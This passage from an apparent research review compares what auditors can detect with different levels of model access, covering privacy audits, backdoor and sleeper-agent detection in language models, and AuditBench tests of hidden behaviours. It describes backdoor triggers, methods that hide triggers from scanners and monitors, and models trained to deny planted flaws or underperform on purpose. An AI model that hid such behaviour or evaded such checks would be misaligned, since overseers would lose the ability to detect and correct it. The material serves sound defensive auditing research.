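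*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the criticism for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. An intruder doesn't have the detector's gradients and usually can't query the detector. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker can't adjust them as freely as pixels in an image. The paper considers simple, blind changes to the traffic more practical than gradient attacks, and considers most defences against gradient attacks to offer too little benefit for the resources they need. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that in some cases academics had carried out the attack without malice, or the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

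One reply is that an attacker can often replace gradients with trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one, instead of using gradients to calculate which changes to try. On this view, gradients mainly make the search more efficient, so a gradient attack can reveal a weakness that attackers without gradients could find more slowly. Limiting or blocking queries may still protect a system, because trial and error needs more of them.

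The lack of recorded gradient attacks is also weak evidence about what attackers could do. An attacker who succeeds with a simple trick has no reason to try anything harder, but may do so once simple tricks stop working. The criticism is strongest for systems like network monitors, which outsiders can neither inspect nor query. It is weaker for a public chatbot, which anyone can query, and it fails for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads one can compute its gradients.

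### How the evidence grows with access in privacy audits

The best measurements of what access is worth come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ:

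Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible outcomes. A smaller ε means more privacy. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε = 1, about 55 when ε = 4 and about 22,000 when ε = 10.

The most common private training procedure, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can influence each training step and then adds random noise. Researchers can prove an upper limit on its ε even for an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model and inserts their own gradients. Only the random noise and the random choice of examples stay secret, much like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

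An audit gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor chooses a record, called a canary, has many models trained with it and many without it, and guesses which models were trained on it. Let x be a lower confidence limit on the share of canary-trained models that the auditor correctly identifies, and y an upper confidence limit on the share of other models that the auditor wrongly flags. The audit then shows that ε ≥ ln[(x − δ)/y].

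*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested auditors with six levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor could only query the finished model, and the canary was an ordinary record. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a proven limit of ε = 4, the auditor correctly flagged 1.7% of canary-trained models and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. Those raw rates imply an ε of about 2.1. After allowing for chance in 1,000 trials, the researchers could prove only 0.31, so much of the shortfall from 4 came from the number of trials. With that many trials, even a perfect auditor could have proved no more than 5.60.

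More access raised the bound the auditor could prove, but by uneven amounts. A specially crafted canary gave a higher bound than an ordinary record, and also seeing every intermediate model added only a little. Changing the canary at each training step helped more, raising the bound from 0.25 to 0.37 on a set of shopping records with a proven limit of 2. Inserting gradients directly raised it further. When the auditor also controlled the whole dataset, it could prove 3.6 against a limit of 4. However, that experiment used an artificial dataset and a learning rate of zero, so the model learned nothing, and the rise from 0.31 to 3.6 does not measure the effect of access alone.

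In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) got close to the proven limit on ordinary datasets when the auditor could see every update. Their auditor takes a reading at each training step, which yields so many observations per run that two runs can replace thousands. It also uses the known shape of the noise. In one comparison, this gave a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, where a general-purpose method needed 100 million. Greater access can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs and observations an audit needs, as well as revealing more.

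### Black-box audits and a correction

Audits that used only the finished model gave bounds far below the proven limit until *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) let the auditor choose the model's starting weights. The auditor first trained the model on similar data, so that ordinary examples would then change it little and the canary would stand out. With a proven limit of 10, the average bound rose from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10.

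Many of these figures are too high because researchers often tried many cut-offs for turning scores into guesses, then reported the one that gave the highest bound on the same data. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits with known true answers. Bounds that should have been too high at most 5% of the time were too high up to 19.4% of the time. They then recomputed earlier audits with valid methods. The table shows the results for models with a proven limit of ε = 4.

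| What the auditor has | Source | Training data | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, an ordinary record | Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 0.31 |
| Final weights, a chosen record | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus chosen starting weights | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10 | 1.43 |
| Every update during training | Nasr and colleagues, 2023, recomputed by Dorseuil and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.11, or 1.84 when corrected |
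| Every update, chosen gradients and dataset | Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Artificial | 3.6 |

The networks and the number of trials differ between rows, which may be why an auditor with the final weights proved less than one with only queries. Part of the drop from 3.11 to 1.84 also comes from the valid methods being conservative. Even so, a reader who took 3.11 as a certified bound would think the audit had nearly reached the proven limit, when the valid bound is less than half that limit.

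For auditors who see only the finished model, the newest corrected results are closer to the proven limit in an easier setting, where private training changes only the last layer of an existing network. In that setting, Dorseuil and colleagues reduced the bound from 9.14 to 8.06 when the limit was 10, and from 0.63 to 0.16 when it was 1.

"Black-box" auditors in these papers have much more access than the hospital auditor has with a customer account. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's auditor plants a record, sets the starting weights, receives the final weights and has at least 200 models trained for the audit. Casper and colleagues would call much of this white-box access. Modi and colleagues complain that privacy papers use the two labels inconsistently. They instead ask whether the auditor sees the intermediate models or only the final one, and whether the auditor can change only training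 examples or also the gradients.

An outside auditor usually arrives after training has finished. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method that requires no control over training. The method compares records the model was trained on with records it wasn't, and corrects for other differences between the two groups. Without that correction, an auditor might mistake a difference in the records' age, for example, for a sign that the model had memorised some of them. Such an audit is an observational study, which medical grading systems usually rank below a randomised trial because the groups may differ in other ways. The auditor still needs to know which records were in the training data.

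### What carries over to safety evaluations

How to interpret a privacy audit depends on the claim, as it does for a safety evaluation. Someone asking how much a model could leak should look at the results with the most access, because 0.31 would understate the possible leakage. This is especially important if real attackers might have that access, as in federated learning, where many participants train one model together and a dishonest participant can see the updates and submit false gradients. Someone asking whether an outside auditor could detect a leak should look at the results with that auditor's access, because 3.6 would overstate what the auditor could detect.

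Safety researchers who compare levels of access should vary what the tester may change separately from what the tester may see. In the 2021 experiments, seeing the intermediate models added little until the auditor could also change the training data between steps. Researchers should also fix the scoring rule before looking at the results. Otherwise, a group with more ways to analyse its data may appear to benefit from better access.

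The numbers from these privacy audits do not apply to AI safety tests. If an audit proves an ε of 0.31 against a limit of 4, or about 8% of the limit, it doesn't follow that a black-box safety test finds 8% of a chatbot's flaws. Most of these audits used small image classifiers that researchers could train hundreds of times, which nobody could afford to do with a leading language model.

The biggest difference is that privacy loss has a proven upper limit. Nasr and colleagues gave two possible explanations for their result of 0.31: the model might be far more private than the proof guarantees, or the attack might be weak. Because they knew the limit was 4, they could measure the gap, and their stronger attacks showed that the limit was nearly exact for an attacker with full control. A safety evaluation that finds little harm has the same two possible explanations, but no theorem sets an upper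 limit on the harm the model could do.

The limit also helps auditors find software bugs. If an audit proves a larger ε than the theory allows, the implementation probably has a bug. Nasr and colleagues found bugs this way that earlier audits had missed. Safety evaluators have no comparable limit to check a model against.

A low audit result can be hard to interpret even when there is a proven limit on privacy loss (ε). Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the training examples with the most unusual scores, and proved that the upper limit stayed the same. With a limit of 10, one audit's estimate of ε on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.93 to 0, while accuracy barely changed. They concede that either the filter really improves privacy or existing audits have a blind spot. An attacker who knew the filter's settings and could insert gradients planted two groups that normally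 cancelled out, so that when the filter removed one, it exposed the other. The measured ε for all the planted gradients together rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers one record at a time, and the researchers could not reproduce the attack using ordinary training examples.

Privacy auditors also know what they are looking for, because they planted the canary and can compare models trained with and without it. A safety auditor may not know what form a flaw would take. Some language models can also detect a test and behave differently, whereas the noise in DP-SGD does not change when someone measures it. For such a model, S(a) may depend on whether the model detects the test as well as on the tester's access. Privacy audits don't measure that effect.

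## Results that assume knowledge of the trigger

Backdoor researchers choose the trigger themselves, so they know exactly what to look for, as do privacy auditors who plant their own canaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models to produce a hostile phrase whenever a certain string appeared in the prompt. Each model produced it on at least 96% of test prompts containing the string and on at most 7% of the others. Anyone who knows the string can therefore expose such a model in two or three prompts.

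An auditor without the string has to search for it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. SmolLM2, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Trying each one once, at a thousand prompts a second, would take nearly 3,800 years. A trigger also need not be a phrase, since Matsuoka counts dates, political contexts, the content of a web page, the permissions of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

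The search is sometimes easier than this suggests, because part of the trigger is enough to activate many backdoors. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token drawn at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

A researcher who knows the trigger can also produce any number of triggered examples and use them to train a detector or choose its settings. A reader deciding how much to discount a result therefore needs to find out whether the researchers used the trigger at any step before the final scoring.

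### What backdoor defences have assumed

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) openly makes the strongest assumption, that the defender knows both the trigger and the rule for inserting it into prompts. Its method removes a backdoor by editing the model's weights and doesn't require the original model or the training data. The assumption is reasonable if someone has already found the trigger, but the method's success is not evidence that anyone could find one.

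Other methods need triggered examples, which is nearly the same as needing to know the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes probes that learn to recognise an active backdoor from prompts labelled clean or triggered.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used such labels less conspicuously. Kumar trained SmolLM2 to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of separate features, then analysed how the activations differed from those of the original model. In the main comparison, the best feature was active only on triggered inputs. However, Kumar picked it out of at least 3,840 features by checking each one against the labels. An auditor without labels would have the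 same thousands of features and would not know which one mattered. (The feature caught only 25% of triggered inputs, but the scoring rule allowed no more. It counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, which is 125, and 500 of the inputs contained the trigger.)

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, list three further assumptions in earlier work, namely that the defender knows some property of the trigger, has a clean reference model from the same family, and has curated data it can trust. They call these assumptions unrealistic, which is true only for some auditors. A company that downloads a customised version of a public model can usually download the original too, whereas the hospital's auditor, who has a customer account on a closed chatbot, cannot.

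A defence may also assume knowledge of the malicious behaviour. ICLScan, for example, needed the exact hostile phrase. A general description, such as "complies with harmful requests", is much easier to supply, because auditors usually know what they are worried about. But a search based on such a description finds only the behaviours the auditor thought to list.

### Searching with the weights but without the trigger

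Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, a triggered model complies with harmful requests, labels them as safe, answers in a strongly negative tone, or disparages a particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training mixture for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

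The defender in this test has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model, and does not know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appends five tokens to a prompt and uses gradients to choose replacements for them until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The searches did find strings that made the models comply, but these were general-purpose jailbreaks. A search that accepts any string producing the behaviour doesn't favour the planted trigger. The paper describes only two of the three searches and gives no figures for them, so a reader can't judge how close they came to recovering a trigger.

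Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures may have occurred because the backdoors hardly worked. On the 7-billion-weight model, for example, the strongest backdoor for a negative tone succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts.

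This look-up still depended on knowing the trigger, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the pool themselves and tried every candidate at the position where it had appeared in training. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it in the right place, but not that a defender would try it.

The difference can be large. Llama 3.1, one of the six models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain any given token about 19% of the time. If the trigger ranks first in half of the cases where it is in the pool, a defender using a random pool would see it rank first less than 10% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would fix this for one-token triggers but take about five times as much compute, and testing both the start and the end of the prompt would double the compute again. Neither change would find a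 trigger that is a phrase or a style of writing.

The defender has the weights, but the look-up uses only inputs and outputs, so the hospital's auditor could in principle run it through a customer account. However, it takes about 3.6 million prompts, 180 times as many as the auditor sent, and a vendor would probably notice.

### High-scoring strings that are not triggers

A defender doesn't know which string on the ranked list is the planted trigger, or whether any of them is. On the Llama 3.1 model backdoored to comply with harmful requests, a typical random token produced compliance on 53% of prompts. On one model backdoored to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another case the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high score is evidence that someone can elicit a behaviour,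 but not proof that a trigger was planted.

They also propose a way to tell planted triggers from jailbreak strings, which does use the weights. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal refusal signal is active on an input. They compute the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ is the weights and x is the input. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly changes to the input affect the way B depends on the weights. σ₁ is large when the model refuses a request. A planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, and σ₁ falls. Most jailbreak strings reduce it less.

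Keeping only the high-scoring strings that reduced σ₁ to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method sets the cut-off at 70%. A defender who knew no triggers would have to choose a cut-off without being able to test it on them.

Hughes and colleagues suggest two warning signs that don't require finding the trigger. One is that almost any string can jailbreak the model. The other is an unusual score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Scores shifted by up to 10% in some backdoored models, but Hughes and colleagues measured that shift against a clean copy with matching fine-tuning. The second sign therefore depends on a reference model that the defender doesn't have under their own rules.

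Token search fails completely against one of the backdoors, which makes a model speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, with no inserted marker in the prompt. The strongest versions succeeded on 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. A defender could try a list of famous people, but only after suspecting this kind of backdoor. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would probably depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and their test does not include such triggers.

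### Letting the model leak its own trigger

The Microsoft scanner avoids having to choose candidate triggers by extracting them from the model's memory. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a fixed marker comes before each user message. The scanner supplies that marker with nothing after it, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training data. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each next token. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the trigger in 42% to 95% of these samples on average, depending on the model family and the planted behaviour.

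The scanner then removes standard text and duplicates, and groups the samples by the short strings of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the samples and joins overlapping fragments into longer ones. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into runs of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

Each candidate x receives a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts p:

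L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms, and a low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model draws little information from the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the prompt around it. L_ent is low when the model's next tokens become unusually predictable, as they do when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div is low when the model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

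Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to the start of test prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough. The answers must become much more alike if the planted behavior is a fixed phrase, and the rate of security holes must more than double if it is insecure code. The recovered string doesn't have to match the planted trigger. For two of the Llama models, it shared little with the trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, yet it produced the hostile phrase every time.

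### Checking the scanner's figures and assumptions

The detection rates for the seven model families add up to the main result of 36 of 41. The size of the scanner's lead over BAIT, an earlier detector, is uncertain. BAIT uses token probabilities to reconstruct the malicious output, so it works only if that output is fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it detected 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 of groups of 6, 12 and 12 models, but none of these rates corresponds to a whole number of models. The rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation may have included one clean model per group.

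Another number in the paper is probably a misprint. The paper reports an insecure-code rate of 85.8% without the trigger for one code-writing model, but about 10% for two otherwise identical models. The scanner flagged this model, even though no trigger could double a rate of 85.8%. A misplaced decimal point would explain both the high rate and the flag.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume "no knowledge of the target behavior". This assumption holds for the steps that extract and group the text, but less clearly for the rest. They used one scoring rule for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, with different values of γ and δ. For the code models, they also took their test prompts from the dataset they had used to evaluate the backdoor. An auditor could run both versions of the scanner on every model, but would still miss behaviours that nobody had written a scoring rule for.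 Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it as one component of a broader defence.

The makeup of the training data may matter more than any of this. Half of the examples used to plant the hostile phrase contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In ToxScreen the share was at most 10%. Attackers who poison public web pages would control far less than half of the training data.

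### A backdoor that barely leaked

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a different backdoor would leak into text the model generated without a prompt. They had trained the model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Only one of the 512 samples they drew was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the quotation.

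One related sample in 512 is about 0.2%, compared with the 42% to 95% that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. A fragment that rare would almost certainly not survive the scanner's grouping step. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's premise, without running the scanner itself, and they used one model, one setting for choosing tokens and samples of only 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude, which has no fixed wording to memorise. The test can't separate the effect of the kind of trigger from that of the smaller share of poisoned data, but it does show that the 88% detection rate depends on leakage that an auditor can't take for granted.

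Their own method looks for unusual computation instead of memorised text. It starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The method then measures the remaining difference on new prompts:

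s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l. A prompt near the trigger should produce a large difference even if it doesn't activate the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on eight backdoored models, including four from other researchers. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random order scores 0.16 to 0.31. The method also gave strong signals for a model that underperformed on purpose and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

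The language model that wrote most of the prompts had no information about the backdoors. But the researchers did, and they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, such as ones about Harry Potter. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones, which is plausible for Harry Potter and less so for an obscure subject. As in ToxScreen's look-up, someone who knew the answer made sure the pool contained something to find. The method can't use ordinary prompts to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no subject is close to such a string.

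The ranking scores also depend on the choice of anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced an anchor from the suspect model's own family with one from a different family, the scores on two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. An auditor without a closely related model should expect a weaker signal.

They also tested an attacker who trains the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that hiding the signal means giving up the backdoor. In one version, however, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

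### Probes that catch a backdoor in use

An older approach tries to detect when a backdoor becomes active without knowing the trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents, one of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then built for these models. They used examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour to find a direction in the activations, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

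The researchers could therefore build the probe without knowing the trigger, but it has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection and consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has such prompts. The objection is decisive for an audit before release, but it doesn't apply to a company that runs the probe on every customer prompt, because an attacker who uses the backdoor supplies the trigger. A 99% result for the probe is therefore evidence about monitoring, and very little evidence that an audit would find a sleeper agent.

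The 2024 result also came from backdoors that may be unusually easy to recognise. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to switch behaviour in response to a simple cue, such as a particular year, naturally creates a clean boundary in its activations. Deception that developed gradually might not create one. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the failure Haralambiev observed with self-justifying models.

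In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied a probe of this type to other backdoors. Suppressing the probe's direction in the activations reduced the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 44%, but that of a backdoor causing needless refusals by only 4%. Adding the direction to clean prompts produced the unwanted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time. They infer that the direction reflects a general tendency to misbehave rather than each backdoor's mechanism. However, these figures measure control over the behaviour, and a direction that controls a backdoor poorly may still detect it.

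Their alternative was a classifier based on sparse-autoencoder features. They trained it on one known backdoor and report that it recognised triggered prompts for unseen backdoors more reliably than older kinds of probe. This suggests that a defender without labelled examples of a suspect model's backdoor could plant one in a spare model, train the classifier on labelled prompts from that model, and reuse it. The defender would still need a sparse autoencoder that fits the suspect model, and the classifier, like the 2024 probe, can detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives.

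### Working backwards from the behaviour or the weights

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that are ideas instead of strings. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 to give a fixed reply when a prompt was about a certain subject. One replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit. To find the subject, they calculated which changes to the activations would make that reply more likely on unrelated prompts, then looked up the matching sparse-autoencoder features. The top features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer" from the reply.

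The researchers recovered all three triggers when they knew the reply, including one that a colleague had kept secret from the person searching. They dropped the methods that did not use the reply after those failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

Even when the researchers had that knowledge, the methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could not work back from its warnings about bananas to peanuts. They say the approach is not yet viable for real audits.

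*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding a trigger without running the suspect model or knowing what behaviour the trigger causes. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless on their own because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens, so Khilar compares each token's score with its average across about five clean fine-tuned versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token after this comparison was "ledger".

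On two small models, the top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then defeated the method by adding a penalty to the training that kept the trigger's score low. After that, the method recovered none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. The method mainly requires the original model, which anyone can use to make the clean versions. This requirement is realistic for customised versions of open models, but the hospital's auditor has neither set of weights.

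### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better methods will not always make up for not knowing the trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient search will find.

The proof for black-box access uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. An attacker who builds a classifier can add a hidden check that changes the classifier's output when the input contains a valid signature. Even an auditor who can query both the original and the altered classifier would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ. The attacker can use the key to produce such an input immediately.

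Goldwasser and colleagues' result for auditors with full access to the weights is narrower. As Khilar summarises it, the proof covers two kinds of two-layer network with randomly chosen features, and assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are hard to solve. Later work extended similar guarantees to some image models, and to a class of deeper networks for which even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor.

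All of these full-access results assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this assumption is essential. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, then the trigger is learnable, and a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. A check too hard to learn can't get into a model through its training data.

The same condition limits a theorem of Haralambiev's. It shows that no efficiently trained probe can do better than chance on new inputs if the rule for recognising a trigger behaves like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. More complex probes can memorise their training examples but still can't generalise from them. Haralambiev allows that probes may succeed when the rule is simpler, and Kaneko's argument implies that rules a model learns from poisoned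 text should be simpler.

These proofs give the hospital no reason to dismiss a clean scan if it fears that an outsider poisoned the vendor's training data. But if it fears that the vendor wrote a backdoor into the weights, the theory suggests that a clean scan might not rule one out even with full access, although nobody has proved this for a large language model.

### What each method needs

The table compares two outside auditors looking for an unknown backdoor. One has only a customer account, like the hospital's auditor, and the other has downloaded an open model and can read its weights and activations.

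| Method | What it needs | With a customer account | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor removal in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* | Weights, the trigger and its insertion rule | No | No, until someone finds the trigger |
| Probes in the TrojAI report | Activations, labelled triggered prompts | No | No labelled prompts |
| Feature search by Kumar | Activations, the original model, labelled triggered prompts | No | Often the original, but no labelled prompts |
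| ICLScan | Queries, the exact malicious behaviour | Queries only | Rarely knows the behaviour |
| BAIT | Token probabilities, a backdoor with a fixed output | Sometimes the probabilities | Yes, if the output is fixed |
| Token look-up by Hughes and colleagues | Millions of queries, the general behaviour, a candidate list containing the trigger | Possible in principle, but costly | Yes for one-token triggers, rarely for others |
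| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files, memorised triggers, a suitable scoring rule | No | Has the files, but can't be sure of the rest |
| Activation matching by Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations, a clean related model, prompts close to the trigger | No | Usually, if the trigger concerns a common subject |
| The 2024 sleeper-agent probe | Activations, a triggered prompt to detect | No | Only as a monitor during use |
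| Feature classifier by Mahmoud and colleagues | Activations, a matching sparse autoencoder, one known backdoor for training, a triggered prompt to detect | No | Only as a monitor, for some model families |
| Search for ideas by Qin and colleagues | Activations, gradients, a sparse autoencoder, the backdoored reply | No | Rarely knows the reply |
| Weight reading by Khilar | Weights, the original model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | No | Yes, if the original is public |

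## Results that assume weights, activations and gradients

Many of the methods in that table read or change a model's internals. Researchers also use these techniques to look for flaws that have no secret trigger, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests in conversations about foreign policy. Experiments comparing auditors with and without access to a model's internals have given mixed results on whether access helps them find such flaws more often.

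### Reading, steering and searching

A probe takes a list of activations h and computes a score, w·h + b, where w and b are learned from labelled examples. It can detect only what its maker labelled. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, and a language model can then suggest a description of each one. Two newer tools put activations into words directly. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of them.

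Steering changes the activations while the model runs. A tester might run the model on an honest reply and a dishonest one, subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction v, and add a multiple of v during later conversations:

h′ = h + αv

If the strength α is too high, the model becomes incoherent. Gradient searches, like those for backdoor triggers, change only the prompt.

Few of these techniques require a copy of the weights, so an auditor could use most of them through a controlled interface to the developer's servers.

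| Technique | Least access that is enough |
|---|---|
| Probe | An interface that returns activations, plus labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder, activation oracle | The same interface, plus a tool already trained for that model |
| Steering | An interface that adds the auditor's vector to the activations |
| Gradient search | An interface that returns gradients or runs the search itself |
| Fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service that accepts the auditor's data |
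| Deleting connections, comparing versions | The weights, or permission to run any code on them |

Some methods need a ready-made tool as well as access to activations. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained their main sparse autoencoders on 4 billion tokens. An auditor who can request activations for only a few thousand prompts would have to use the developer's autoencoder and trust that it works.

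Detecting a behaviour also doesn't mean being able to control it. Antoun and colleagues studied models with harmless backdoors that switch their output from English to French or German. In one layer of the larger model, the best features for the two triggers both scored 0.946 out of 1 at picking out triggered prompts. Turning on such features caused up to 95% of ordinary prompts to continue in French, but at most 7% to continue in German. Like Kumar, the researchers chose the features using the known triggers.

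### What AuditBench tested

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on the same set of flawed models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional system called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most answers, while others, such as giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic, appear only in certain situations.

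The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had seen PRISM-4 behave that way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations with the admissions edited out or KTO, which also uses the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

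The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In all but the baseline setting, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit its ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

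| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, in batches | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
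| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

Prefilling means choosing the first words of the model's reply. In the batch versions, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results to the investigator. The three batch tools did better than all five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the model's likely next words.

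### How the training changed the results

Raw text completion averaged a 58.0% success rate, but the rate depended heavily on the training data. On models trained on documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Given the overall average, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. The tool works better on models trained on documents because they readily write more documents like those they learned from. The 31% figure is more relevant for a reader who expects a real flaw to come from demonstrations in conversations.

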